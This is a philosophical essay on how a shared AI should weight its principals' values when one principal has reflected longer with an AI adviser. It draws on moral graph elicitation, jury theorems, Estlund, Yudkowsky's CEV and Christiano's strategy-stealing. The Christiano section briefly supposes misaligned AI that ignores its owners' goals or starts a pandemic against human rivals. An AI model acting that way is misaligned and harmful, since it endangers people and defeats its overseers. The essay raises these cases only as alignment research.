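One objection is that a handoff would disenfranchise people. The essay replies that voters already delegate most decisions to representatives and that few people mind excluding children from elections. It also suggests a compromise in which humans keep control of the solar system while reflective AIs decide how to use distant resources, which most people don't care much about. On the farm, Ann's new values might govern a far field that Bea never visits. The compromise is probably the most attractive part of the proposal, but Bea could agree to it as an ordinary trade even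 if her values and Ann's had equal weight.

The argument gives Ann less support than it seems to. Bentham's Bulldog wants strong evidence that the AIs are aligned and good at philosophy, and a record of good decisions at lower stakes, before anyone hands over control. Ann has met no comparable conditions. If there are no moral facts, Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs to act on a parliament of the theories that humans would hold after ideal reflection. Someone's views would get no extra weight in that parliament because they reflected early.

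### Letting other people judge the change

Ann's claim would be more convincing if it didn't rest on her own word. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) built a process called *moral graph elicitation*, in which other people decide which values are wiser.

A chatbot running on GPT-4 first interviews a participant about what an AI should consider when it answers a difficult request, such as one from a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion. If the participant replies with a slogan, the chatbot asks what she pays attention to when making such choices, or about a time when she lived by that value. It then writes a *values card*, a short list of the things she attends to, leaving out whatever is only a means to something else. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend needs it to be open, but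 she values being able to talk there.

The participant then reads stories, also written by GPT-4, about fictional people who move from one value to another, and says whether each person has become wiser. Here, becoming wiser means that the new value clarifies what really mattered about the old one, or balances it with other important things, so that the person no longer needs the old value in that context. When a majority of participants agree, the system records a link from the less wise value to the wiser one. The cards and links together form the *moral graph*.

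Klingefjord and colleagues find the leading values with PageRank, an algorithm originally designed to rank web pages. A value scores highly if people judge it wiser than other high-scoring values. If one participant thinks A is wiser than B, and another thinks D is wiser than A, the first vote also raises D's score. They compare this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know, then asking those people the same question, and so on.

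The trial had 500 participants, representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. It covered three contentious requests, and the median participant finished in 15 minutes. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 links. In a follow-up survey, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process. The researchers also showed participants their own value beside two neighbours in the graph, one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% agreed that their value's position was fair. Participants were judging only a small part of the graph, so this doesn't show that 89% would accept everything in it. It does suggest that many people can see others rank a different value above theirs without feeling cheated, which gives some reason to hope that Bea might accept a lower weight.

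In this process, a value gains weight when other people judge that moving to it is an improvement, and saying that one has reflected adds nothing. Ann would have to persuade others that someone who went from "land is for people" to "a wood has worth of its own" had learned something. Her months with the adviser would count only if they helped her find a value that others could recognise as wiser.

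Some evidence suggests that this can pick up firsthand experience. In the abortion scenario, Klingefjord and colleagues found 60 conversations in which the participant had considered or had an abortion. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value in those conversations, appearing in 22% of them. As more people took part, it rose to the top of the PageRank results, although its rank by direct votes alone slipped slightly. Nobody had designated any participants as experts. But this is one value in one scenario, and people who have faced a decision haven't necessarily reflected well on it.

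The stories are a weak point. The researchers had GPT-4 write them so that each transition would seem like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story could sway people. If Ann's adviser wrote the story about Ann, Bea would have reason to distrust it. The process also depends on having many judges. With only two principals, each would be the sole judge of the other's change and could veto it.

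After the trial, the team used a small grant, which Klingefjord describes in *Wise AI*, to generate synthetic data and fine-tune an open model. It has since moved towards institutions. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader programme of "thick models of value", which represent values together with the reasons behind them. One aim is to distinguish improvements in values from drift or manipulation. The paper's example is the rejection of slavery, which would look like an arbitrary change of taste in a system that records only preferences. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment* describes a future in which AI representatives negotiate from a detailed understanding of people's core values. Edelman and colleagues say that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

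### What the formula takes for granted

The log-odds rule is a precise tool, and on the farm each of its assumptions is shaky.

The rule assumes that everyone is looking for the same correct answer. *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* describes it as the best rule for people who have identical preferences and want to know which option better serves their common objective. That fits the sisters when they argue about whether cattle are fouling the stream, and it fits fairly well when Ann has found a contradiction in principles they both hold. But when Ann comes to value woodland for itself and Bea doesn't, they no longer have a common objective. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, theorems of this kind apply only to decisions that can be correct or incorrect, and whether values can be either is controversial.

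A defender could reply that moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, may well be true. If Bea thinks there is a 50% chance that the disagreement has a right answer, she should give at least some weight to the evidence about who has found it. This seems fair, but it halves the adjustment to Ann's share, which would be 0.73 if there is a right answer and 0.5 if there isn't, for an average of about 0.61.

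Shapley and Grofman reply differently, by defining the correct choice as the one that an infinitely large electorate would make by majority vote. This makes competence meaningful even without moral facts, but if most people think that land is for people, it also implies that Ann became less competent when she changed her mind. She could appeal instead to what that electorate would choose after everyone had reflected, but nobody knows what that would be.

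Measuring p is also a problem. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, consider a group that has to estimate each expert's competence from past answers. They show that no single rule is best for every possible set of true competences. For short records, they analyse a cautious rule that weights each person by her observed success rate minus one half. This rule can't take full advantage of one outstanding expert, because the group doesn't have enough evidence to know that she is outstanding. Ann has no record at all on questions of value, because nobody has a set of correct answers to check hers against.

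Uncertainty about p doesn't by itself mean that Ann should get no extra weight. Whether she should decide the vote with Bea and Carl depends on the average of the values her p might have. Suppose her p is equally likely to be 0.8, because reflection helped her, or 0.5, because her adviser confused her. The average is 0.65, so the majority should decide. If the group were more confident in the adviser and the average were above 0.69, Ann should decide. A rough idea of who is more reliable can be enough to set the weights. In Shapley and Grofman's five-person example, many different sets of weights produce the same decisions, including 0.26 for each of the top two and 0.16 for each of the others.

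They also suggest that when there is no track record, voters could rate one another's competence and combine the ratings. This resembles the moral graph and is probably the best available answer to the measurement problem. But it measures perceived competence, and someone with a persuasive adviser may seem wiser than she is. People would also have a reason to game any test that gave them extra weight.

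The remaining assumption is that people judge independently. If Ann, Carl and a cousin all reflect, reach a p of 0.8 and judge independently, a majority of the three will be right 89.6% of the time. If they all use the same adviser and it always leads them to the same conclusion, the majority will be right only 80% of the time, no more often than any one of them alone. People who consult the same AI may well make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that shared evidence and shared ways of thinking tend to correlate people's votes, even when nobody influences anyone else directly.

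Shapley and Grofman's partial remedy is to group voters whose judgements are correlated into a bloc with a single weight. Three people with the same adviser and perfectly matching opinions would then have a combined weight of 1.386 instead of 4.159. Four people who are each right with probability 0.6 could outvote them if all four agreed and judged independently. So a group that takes the reliability argument seriously would sometimes have to give people who reflected with AI *less* weight each as more of them used the same system.

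### Ann's authority over herself and over Bea

Another defence of reflected views doesn't depend on measuring anyone's accuracy. *Ideal-advisor theories* hold that what is good for a person depends on what a better-informed version of her would want. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to logic and the relevant facts. In Peter Railton's version, from *Moral Realism* (1986), the informed self advises the actual one. Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids, so drinking them would be good for him.

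This gives Ann a good reason to prefer her new view to her old one. If her months of reflection have brought her closer to what she would want with full information, the AI should act on what she wants now. But this only supports replacing her old values with her new ones at the same weight. Lonnie's informed self has authority over what Lonnie drinks because he is Lonnie, and knowing more about his own stomach doesn't give him authority over what another passenger drinks.

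Ann may not be much closer to full information, either. Edelman and colleagues object that theories of corrected preferences can't settle what "full information" means without a further view about what matters. An adviser who spent months showing Ann films of ancient forests and none of hungry families would have informed her badly, however vivid the films were.

Bentham's Bulldog suggests why Ann's conclusions might matter to Bea. If some things are objectively worth caring about, anyone's idealised self would care about them, which gives Bea a reason to care about them now. Ann's conclusions are then evidence of what Bea would conclude after ideal reflection. The strength of that evidence depends on whether such values exist and how well Ann reflected, which again raises the problems with measuring p. If there are no objective values, it depends on how fundamentally alike the sisters are.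 They grew up on the same farm, which may make them more alike than two strangers or two governments would be. However, the philosopher David Estlund denies that being right would entitle Ann to rule over Bea.

Defenders can fairly point out that equal weights aren't neutral. If Ann has learned something important about the pigs, counting her opinion the same as an unexamined one will lead to more suffering, and the pigs have no vote. Klingefjord and colleagues similarly object that averaging values discards what people have learned. These are real drawbacks, and appealing to fairness between the sisters doesn't remove them.

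However, Ann's learning can count even if her values get no extra weight. Mill thought that people readily accept someone else's greater influence when they feel that she understands the subject better. If Bea feels this about Ann, she can revise her own values, and the target will move towards Ann's view. Ann needs extra weight only if Bea won't listen to her reasons, or hears them and still disagrees. Ann has a good complaint if Bea won't listen, but if Bea hears the reasons and still disagrees, that is some evidence that they aren't as strong as they seem to Ann.

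Mill also worried that people who can get their way without persuading anyone stop giving reasons and become impatient with being told they are wrong. He was warning about a working-class majority, but the warning applies just as well to Ann, who would have less need to explain herself to Bea once she had most of the weight.

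## The case for keeping weights independent of reflection

Bea can answer that Ann has misunderstood what the weights are for. Ann may change her mind as often as she likes, and the AI should serve her new values as fully as it served her old ones. But she and Bea still have half the weight each.

### Weights as claims

The log-odds rule treats a weight as an estimate of how likely someone is to be right. A weight can also represent a claim to be served, much like a share in a company. Someone who owns 10% of a company and spends a year studying its accounts will probably vote more wisely, but she still owns 10%. If the sisters have equal weights because they inherited the farm equally, Ann's months with her adviser haven't changed the inheritance. If the weights were based on who paid for the AI, those months wouldn't change that either. They might make it easier for Ann to walk away from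 the talks, but that would give her leverage whether or not she had reflected well.

Estlund calls the opposite view the "expert/boss fallacy". *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* quotes Jason Brennan's definition of it as the belief that expertise is sufficient reason to hold power over others. For example, a dietician may know better than her neighbour what he should eat, but she still has no right to control what he eats.

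This seems least convincing for the pigs, because Ann isn't asking for anything for herself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, considered a similar complaint about his proposal that a superintelligent AI should do what people would agree in wanting if they knew more and had thought for longer. Someone who is sure that animals matter may want their protection built in from the start, so that she doesn't have to use any of her own influence on it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* answers that other people may not think this is fair, and the programmers have no particular reason to listen to her instead of them. She should therefore have to use part of her influence on the animals. She may not need much, since few people would gain a great deal from hurting animals in a world with superintelligent AI, and a small group that cared strongly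 could prevent it.

Ann can do the same by conceding on footpaths in return for better treatment of the pigs. But if Bea depends on the income from the pig shed, she may want more in return than Ann can offer. If Ann is right about the pigs, this is a serious drawback of treating weights as claims.

Ann's claim to half the weight would also hold if the adviser had led her to some cruel conclusion. Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with showing how dangerous this could be under one version of the moral parliament, in which a lottery makes one person dictator if the talks fail. Suppose 1% of people really want everyone else to live in hell, the other 99% would choose heaven for all, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. The lottery is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, to everyone in the majority. Having nothing is worth 0, so they would do slightly better by handing over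 all the resources in exchange for safety. Yudkowsky accepted this as reason enough never to start negotiations from such a lottery.

The danger here comes mostly from the disagreement point, and choosing a better disagreement point would remove much of the danger. Yudkowsky also suggests a fallback that would exclude anyone who, even after this idealised reflection, would ignore other people's welfare if she had unchecked power. This tests how she would treat the others who have claims, and someone who hasn't yet examined her values could pass it.

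None of this shows that weights should be equal. If Ann had paid for 60% of the land, her weight might reasonably be 0.6, and it would stay there even if Bea had reflected instead of Ann.

### Estlund's objection to ranking judgement

Even if the sisters reject the comparison with shares and agree that better judgement could in principle earn more weight, somebody would still have to say whose judgement is better. Estlund, in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), grants for the sake of argument that some citizens are wiser than others and would use power well. But he assumes that political power needs a justification that nobody could reasonably reject. An objection can be reasonable even if it is mistaken, though some objections don't count, such as a complaint that an arrangement fails to make the objector king. *Authority and Expertise* describes the resulting view that political expertise may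 exist without justifying authority, because claims to have it are not normally acceptable to all reasonable points of view.

Estlund tests this against Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes, which he regards as the hardest case. It is easier to agree on who is educated than on who is wise, and Estlund grants that nobody could reasonably deny that a well-educated population will, other things being equal, rule itself more wisely. But where only some people are well educated, others can reasonably deny that giving them more votes would lead to better government, because the educated may differ from everyone else in ways that cancel out the benefits of their education. For instance, they may have been more racist than others to begin with, and have remained so.

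Organisers could give the extra votes only to a sample of educated people that matches the whole population by race, class and gender, but this approach can correct only for biases that someone can identify and measure. If a critic points out that the sample is unbalanced by religion, the organisers can fix that too. If another suspects that it contains too many racists, they have no realistic way to check. A third may suspect only that some unnoticed trait goes along with education. Estlund imagines, for example, that highly educated people turn out to be more sexually frustrated than others and so govern with an irrational puritanism, which nobody would have thought to correct for.

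Estlund thinks the critic's suspicions need not be crazy or malicious, given the history of arrangements that favoured some citizens over others. On his view, one reasonable objection is enough to defeat the justification, even if the critic is wrong.

Estlund's argument about university degrees applies readily to AI-assisted reflection. Bea can agree that everyone would judge better after good reflection with an AI, and still deny that those who have had it so far judge better than those who haven't. The first people to have strong AI advisers may be richer than average, or readier to trust machines. A group could correct for wealth when it sets the weights. But if most of those people used the same few AI systems, and the systems share a bias that nobody has noticed, correcting for wealth won't remove it. Shapley and Grofman's approach would require someone to estimate how far a shared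 adviser has correlated people's opinions, while under Estlund's, Bea needs only a reasonable suspicion of such a bias to object.

Estlund also rejects, on the same grounds, the claim that rural voters or victims of injustice have a special insight that should earn them more votes. So by this argument, Bea can't demand extra weight for having done more of the farm work and knowing the land better.

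The strength of this argument depends on which suspicions are reasonable, and Estlund offers no general account of that. If independent testers had examined Ann's adviser for years and found no slant, a specific accusation of bias would be hard to sustain. No amount of testing would remove the vaguer suspicion that something must be wrong, which makes it a weaker ground for refusing Ann than Estlund allows. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan concedes that rule by the competent seems to fail the test of reasonable acceptance, but replies that universal suffrage is even more unjust.

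Ann could also ask whether equal weights pass the test, since she objects to them. Estlund admits that his argument doesn't establish equal votes, which would need another basis, such as procedural fairness or equal respect. He also doubts that votes should always be equal. Legislators, for example, have more votes than other citizens on what becomes law, and someone in Rhode Island has more influence than a New Yorker over the make-up of Congress. But the inheritance already gives Bea a reason for equal weights, so she needs Estlund's argument only to block reflection as a reason for changing them.

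A group can keep weights independent of reflection and still make use of good judgement. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that a well-functioning representative democracy produces rule by the competent while escaping Estlund's objections. On the farm, Bea could let Ann decide about the pigs for a year, then take the decision back if she didn't like the results. Ann would have more influence that year because Bea had lent it to her.

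### Equal shares as a settlement

Even people who reject both arguments may want to avoid a fight over the weights. A *Schelling point*, or focal point, is an option that people can settle on because it stands out to all of them. Two friends who lose each other in an unfamiliar town might both go to the main square, even though neither particularly likes it.

Yudkowsky argues for giving everyone alive an equal weight partly to avoid what the Arbital page calls a "slap-fight over who gets to rule the world". If Alice wants a powerful AI to serve her values and not Bob's, she has to convince Carol and Dennis that her values are closer to theirs than Bob's are. At that point, they may as well all agree to include everybody. The proposal leaves out the dead for the same reason, since they can't withdraw their support.

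The same idea appears in the comments on *Moral Alignment* (2025), an essay arguing that AI should serve all sentient beings. One commenter holds that including someone in the target only reflects the need to cooperate with her to get the AI built, not a judgment of her moral status. Another prefers giving each living person an equal share, because a fight for control would be so much worse than any reasonable division that the details are hardly worth disputing. A simple rule gives people less to fight over and should also be easier to check in the AI's instructions.

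Extra weight for reflection would make a poor focal point, because its size would depend on a guess about how often Ann is right. Rivals would also have to agree on how much reflection counts and which AI systems are good enough to provide it, and each would have an interest in the answers.

But equal shares may not stand out as clearly as Yudkowsky hopes. A comment on the Arbital page lists other defensible rules, such as weights based on current influence, or equal weights for everyone who has ever lived. It also suggests that if the aim is to prevent conflict, the natural approach is to give each person just enough influence that she has no reason to break the agreement. Equal shares would give many investors, regulators and AI researchers a reason to break it, because they would lose much of their current influence. In the discussion of *Moral Alignment*, a sceptic knows of no bargain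 that has ever weighted everyone in the world equally, and expects a few powerful people to agree on some ad hoc division instead.

These are strong objections to the prediction that governments or companies would accept equal weights. They are weaker objections to the idea that weights should ignore reflection, since none of the rival rules depends on how well anyone has thought. The sisters are in an easier position than strangers would be, because they have already agreed on 0.5 each and can both appeal to that agreement.

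### Separating deliberation from competition

A fixed weight in a shared target may not protect someone who thinks slowly if others can gain wealth or political power while she decides, and then demand new terms. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a way to prevent this.

Christiano uses *deliberation* to cover working out what one wants, learning about the world, and talking through disagreements, and *competition* to cover things like making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. Christiano worries that competition will shape people's values by pushing them towards whatever ideas spread best, and towards relying on whichever AI is available first, before they have good reason to trust its judgement.

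Christiano would prefer to *decouple* deliberation from competition, so that rivals go on competing through their AI systems while they deliberate separately and at their own pace. They could instead agree to stop competing until they had both finished thinking, but he thinks this is a lot to ask, because they would have to halt both fighting and any economic development that might give one of them an advantage later.

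Each party first hands its resources to an AI that is trying to do what that party wants. The AI invests and defends those resources and keeps the party safe. It can do most of this without knowing the party's final aims, because money, knowledge and security are useful for almost any aim. Once the party has decided on its final aims, it tells the AI, which uses the influence it has built up to pursue them.

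Suppose two groups begin with 100 units each. One puts an AI in charge of its resources, which grow by 10% a year. The other leaves its resources in a bank at 2% while it deliberates. After ten years the first group has about 259 units and the second about 122, so the second group's share has dropped from a half to roughly a third. If both groups had used equally good AI systems, each would have about 259 units, and neither would have lost relative influence by taking time to deliberate.

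This depends on what Christiano calls the *strategy-stealing assumption*, which is that for any strategy an AI with its own aims could use to gain long-run influence, a similarly sized group of humans has a comparable one available. The assumption can fail in several ways. An AI that doesn't care about people could start a pandemic, which would hurt its human rivals far more than the AI itself. Safety measures could make the humans' AI systems slower or less capable than their competitors. And if an AI isn't really working toward its owners' goals, they may have to compete with it too.

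One reader replied to Christiano that in a strange enough situation, an AI may be unable to infer what its owners want, and the owners may not know either. The AI would then have to ask them to deliberate in a hurry, which decoupling was supposed to prevent. Christiano imagined deliberation taking ten years or more, perhaps as long as a generation, but conceded that people might not get that much time.

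The idea needs some adjustment for Ann and Bea because they share one AI. The AI would keep Bea's weight at 0.5 and avoid using up options she might later want. Keeping her weight fixed would not be enough, since equal weights didn't stop her from trading away the grazing land before she knew she would come to prize it. To protect her ability to reflect slowly, the AI would have to refuse some deals she currently finds acceptable, or at least make them reversible. Christiano leans towards something similar for society as a whole. He would consider restricting some kinds of binding commitment that AI could make possible, and accepts that this is paternalistic.

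### Reasoning without competitive pressure

Decoupling also protects people who deliberate badly. Christiano imagines Alice, who never wants to think about what happens to her resources, Bob, whose community reasons so poorly that it reaches insane conclusions, and Charlie, who is so careless that he eventually drives himself mad or builds an AI that doesn't share his aims. Competition would normally shift influence from these people to others who took more care. With perfect decoupling they keep their influence, and Christiano admits that huge resources could go to projects that nobody really likes.

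He still favours decoupling, though not with complete confidence. Competition is an unreliable check, and a careful group could check itself by looking for choices that would make it lose out to rivals and asking whether it stood by them anyway. Societies could also keep some harmless forms of competition. For instance, states might compete to be good places to live rather than to win wars.

Wei Dai, who has long written about AI and moral reasoning, doubts that this would be enough. Dai suggests that people may reason as well as they do only because of competition. In this view, modern standards of reasoning came largely from the European Enlightenment and spread through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest and keep up with richer countries. Without that pressure, standards could drift. Beliefs might then change as arbitrarily as fashions in clothes, since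 people choose both partly to signal something about themselves. New technology can also disrupt good habits, as Dai thinks cable news and social media already have.

Christiano replied that he saw little evidence of permanent decline. Violence or insecure property seemed to him essential to many of the cases where societies had gone backwards, and secure shares would remove both. Dai agreed that direct evidence was hard to find, since nobody can see the far future, but pointed to what looked like severe decline in American political argument on both left and right.

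Dai and Christiano also estimated the size of the problem, though both offered their figures only as guesses. Dai thought that bad deliberation would easily lose more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that about 10% would be lost to "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10% to "hard" ones. He thought that competitive discipline might halve the loss from easy failures but would do little about most of the hard ones. On his figures, giving up that discipline would lose roughly 5% of the future's potential value. Dai's figure is for the total loss and doesn't include an estimate of how much competition could prevent.

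Dai's pessimism is at least as much of a problem for giving reflected views more weight as it is for decoupling. If most people reason badly even with plenty of time, Ann's months of reflection are weak evidence that she is right. Competition wouldn't select for the right values either, since a community can beat its rivals by working harder or caring less about pigs. It works fairly well against some mistakes about facts.

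Dai's worry has a parallel in political science. Shapiro (2017), in *Collusion in Restraint of Democracy*, argues that deliberation weakens the competition between political programmes on which healthy democracy depends. He adds that people with strong preferences and plenty of money easily take over institutions meant to encourage deliberation. The second point is a particular problem for Ann, because if reflection earned extra weight, those who could afford the most reflection would be most likely to gain that weight.

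### Changing one's own share and persuading others

Fixed weights still let Ann do a lot with what she has learned. She can devote her half of the target to woodland without proving to anyone that her new values are better. She can also show Bea her conversations with the adviser and try to persuade her. If she succeeds, both halves of the target will favour woodland, which is more than Ann could have got from a larger weight.

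But persuasion makes it hard to separate deliberation from competition. Christiano points out that people need to talk to one another to deliberate well, because others have had experiences and thought of arguments that they haven't. The same conversations also let people mislead each other or play on each other's fears. Each side then has a reason to race to become cleverer than the other, when both might have preferred to go slowly.

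Christiano suggests that the parties could think separately for a long time before they meet again, or agree early on not to race ahead or manipulate each other. Separation stops them from learning from each other, and one of them may have turned hostile by the time they meet. An agreement requires some way to tell manipulation from honest argument. Dai remarked that hardly anyone is working on this, though in a sane civilisation many people would be. Christiano doubts that there is a clean answer. On the farm, Ann would argue with the help of a strong adviser and Bea would argue alone, so Ann could get nearly everything she wanted even if the weights stayed at 0.5 each.

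## The case for equal reflective resources before any reweighting

Bea can accept that reflection might earn someone more weight, and object only that Ann had months of free time and a strong adviser while Bea had neither. On this view, the weights should stay as they are until Bea has had comparable time and help to think through her own values.

Ann has reflected more than Bea because she had more time and money. Those advantages aren't a fair reason to give one principal more influence than another over a target they share, so the difference in reflection can't yet justify a difference in weight. Someone who treats weights as fixed claims would consider the matter settled, but Bea would have to reconsider Ann's request after getting her own chance to reflect.

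### Why unequal means matter

The philosopher John Rawls argued similarly that political liberties, such as voting and standing for office, should have a *fair value*. Peter's *The Political Egalitarian's Dilemma* explains this to mean that people with similar gifts and motivation should have roughly the same chance of influencing government policy, whatever their social class. Rawls made this demand only for the political liberties. By the same reasoning, Ann may use her adviser to plan her own life however she likes, and Bea has a complaint only when Ann tries to use the advantage to gain more weight for her values.

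The political scientists Jack Knight and James Johnson ask for equal opportunity of political influence, which means that asymmetries between people should neither give anyone an unfair advantage nor put anyone at an unfair disadvantage. The sisters could remove the unfair advantage by taking away Ann's adviser, but to remove the unfair disadvantage they have to give Bea what she lacks. Fung (2005), in *Deliberation Before the Revolution*, quotes them as caring most about the disadvantage, because people need a certain level of income and resources to develop the basic capacities for taking part.

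Many deliberative democrats think each speaker's influence should match the strength of her reasons. *Democratic Equality Beyond Deliberation* describes this ideal as among the most influential accounts of equality in public debate. If Bea has had no chance to work out her reasons, the ideal may seem to favour Ann only because the sisters would be comparing Ann's best arguments with whatever Bea can think of after putting the children to bed.

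Ann can reply that where her knowledge came from doesn't affect how good it is. If she has a 0.8 probability of being right, that probability is the same whether she earned her free time or inherited it. Her reply is correct on this point, so waiting can be fair to Bea and still bad for the pigs.

However, letting Bea reflect also produces evidence that the sisters can't get by studying Ann alone. When only Ann had reflected and the sisters disagreed, Ann's view had about a 73% chance of being right. If Bea reflects, also reaches 0.8, and still disagrees, that chance falls to 50%. If she instead comes to agree with Ann, and they have judged independently, their shared view has about a 94% chance of being right.

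The requirement also gives Ann a reason to share the adviser or look after the children, because she has to wait for Bea before her own reflection can earn her extra weight. If early reflection could earn her that weight at once, she would gain by keeping the adviser to herself.

### What the principals should equalise

"Comparable means" could refer to several things. Moscrop and Warren, in *When is Deliberation Democratic?*, distinguish equal opportunities to participate from equity in processes and outcomes, which differ widely. Suppose Ann and Bea share the farm with their brother Carl, who distrusts AI, and a cousin, Dora, who left school at 15 and finds long arguments hard to follow. Ann offers to put everyone on an equal footing.

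| What they equalise | Bea, who is busy | Carl, who is sceptical | Dora, who has less education |
|---|---|---|---|
| A licence to the same AI | Has no time to use it | Leaves it unused | Gets less out of it than Ann |
| Hours for reflection | Can now reflect | May reflect without the AI | Covers less ground in each hour |
| Ability to use the AI | Has the skill but still needs the hours | Has the ability and may decline to use it | Gets coaching or a plainer adviser |
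| Quality of the result | May need more or fewer hours than Ann | Has to meet a standard he may reject | May need help for years |

A licence is cheap and easy to check, but it may change very little. Fung describes a case from Oregon in 1990, when the state wanted to know which values should guide its health coverage for poor residents. It held 46 community meetings that were, by all accounts, well run. Of the 1,003 people who took part, 70% worked in health care or mental health, 67% were college graduates, and only 9.4% had no medical insurance. The uninsured had less time and less confidence, and the organisers hadn't sought them out, though nobody had tried to exclude them.

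Equal hours for reflection would solve most of Bea's problem, provided someone pays for her leave and childcare. Carl might spend his hours reading or talking to neighbours. It would be odd not to count this as reflection, since his complaint would be that he lacked a fair chance to think, and he has had one.

Dora's case needs something more. The economist Amartya Sen objected to Rawls that people differ in how well they can turn the same resources into things they value. Sen proposed looking instead at *capabilities*, meaning what a person is actually able to do or be. Bohman (1996), in *Deliberazione pubblica*, the Italian edition of *Public Deliberation*, applies this to politics and argues that equal resources and opportunities aren't enough without equal political capabilities. Otherwise deliberation may most benefit those who were already best off.

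Knight and Johnson list three relevant capabilities: forming authentic preferences, using cultural resources effectively, and having basic cognitive skills, the last of which they consider the most important. The first responds to *adaptive preferences*, where people in bad circumstances learn to want less. Bea may say she doesn't mind what happens to the wood because nobody has ever asked her, or because she has thought about it while feeding the pigs and really doesn't mind. Anyone certifying her preferences as authentic must first decide which is true, and that comes close to deciding the argument between the sisters.

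Peter generalises this into a dilemma. A weak criterion of equality covers only all-purpose means, such as rights and income, and can leave people very unequal in their ability to use them. A strong criterion covers those abilities, but it requires contested judgements that people must accept before the discussion begins. For example, if people must complete a course before taking part, a minority will find it harder to object that the course is biased. The organisers may end up including marginalised people on the dominant group's terms. For an AI adviser, the equivalent would be a rule that Dora must finish a reasoning course designed by the company that built Ann's adviser.

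The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson propose answering this dilemma by keeping every condition open to revision. Peter accepts that this is the only plausible way to proceed but argues that the dilemma remains, because any decision the group makes today depends on the conditions in force today. Peter leans towards the weak criterion.

That seems right for the farm, but the weak criterion requires more than it first appears to. It covers money and time, which are useful for almost any purpose, so paid leave and childcare count as well as the licence. Coaching for Dora goes further, but it's fairly harmless if she can choose her own coach and stop when she likes. Requiring everyone to reach the same quality of reflection is much worse, because whoever writes the test decides what good reflection looks like, and Ann's conclusions would probably become the model answer. Without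 a test, though, the family won't know how well anyone has reflected.

### Full equality or a minimum

Suppose Ann has had 200 hours with her adviser. The family could give everyone else 200 hours, or it could guarantee everyone access to a minimum, such as 40 hours.

Equality isn't enough, because the family could achieve it by giving nobody any time. Estlund gives the example of a debate in which the two sides could have 50 and 60 minutes, or two minutes each. The second arrangement is equal, but the debate would be useless. So even someone who wants full equality has to say how much reflection is enough.

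Bohman proposes a minimum threshold of effectiveness, under which everyone who deliberates should be able to expect to influence the outcome on at least some issues some of the time. People below the threshold are in *political poverty*, and a good sign of this is that they can't get a public discussion started. As Peter quotes him, such people suffer twice, since they are shut out of the discussion but still count as having agreed to the result. On the farm, the family could ask whether Bea has ever reopened a question herself. If only Ann's concerns lead to new talks, Bea is probably below the threshold, even if she has a licence.

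Knight and Johnson criticised Bohman for concentrating on a minimum. Which standard is better depends partly on whether further reflection brings more weight. If the family treats reflection as something a person either has or hasn't done, a minimum is enough, since hours beyond it add no weight. But if weight keeps rising with reliability, people who can reflect beyond the minimum keep an advantage. Suppose Bea's 40 hours bring her p to 0.7, while Ann's is 0.8. When they disagree, Ann's view still has a 63% chance of being right, and she could ask for 63% of the seats.

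Whether the sisters need equal access also depends on what they use the AI for. Bea can learn a great deal about her own values without matching Ann hour for hour, and the later hours probably teach less than the early ones. But in a negotiation, even a good adviser leaves her at a disadvantage if Ann's is better. A guaranteed minimum seems reasonable for reflection, but when the sisters bargain, they should have equally capable help or use a single neutral mediator.

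A minimum also has a practical advantage. AI advisers keep improving, and if Ann goes on reflecting while Bea catches up, they may never reach full equality. The family can reach a minimum and then proceed with the talks.

### Giving a whole population the means

Four relatives can give one another time to reflect by sharing childcare. Giving everyone that time is a much larger undertaking when the principals are countries with millions of citizens each. The political scientist James Fishkin describes the difficulty as a *trilemma*. Political equality, deliberation and mass participation are all worth having, but familiar institutions that achieve two of them tend to fail at the third.

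A *mini-public* is a randomly chosen group of citizens who study and discuss an issue on behalf of a larger public. Everyone has an equal chance of being chosen and the members deliberate, but almost no one else takes part. Open public meetings combine deliberation with wide participation, but the people who turn up are unrepresentative, as they were in Oregon. Elections and referendums combine participation with equal votes, but having one vote among millions gives people little reason to study the question.

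Fishkin has spent much of his career on the first option, through Deliberative Polls, which survey a random sample before and after it deliberates. In a Japanese poll in 2011, support for moving to individually funded pensions fell from 69% to 29% once participants had considered the risk they would take on. The philosopher Cristina Lafont asks why citizens who didn't take part should defer to people whose new opinions they may not share. Fishkin replies that a government has to listen to some version of public opinion, and that a considered version with public reasons behind it is better than a reaction to headlines. That is a good argument for consulting the sample, but the poll doesn't give citizens outside the sample any means of reflecting, so it can't satisfy someone who wants those means to be equal.

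Fishkin's fuller answer is *Deliberation Day*, which he and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed in 2004. The country would pay everyone a stipend to spend a national holiday deliberating. People would meet locally in groups of about 500, split into smaller groups of about a dozen, and then come back together to question competing experts and politicians. The small groups are essential because if each of 10 million adults addressed all the others for 50 minutes, the speeches would last about 950 years.

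Critics called the idea utopian because of the expense. Including 100 million people would take 200,000 gatherings and more than 8 million small groups. A stipend of $150 each would come to $15 billion, before paying for rooms or moderators. Fishkin thinks online meetings could cut the cost greatly. He and colleagues at Stanford have developed an automated moderator for small video discussions and used it in several Deliberative Polls, including one in Tokyo about solar energy. He says controlled experiments are still needed to establish how good it is.

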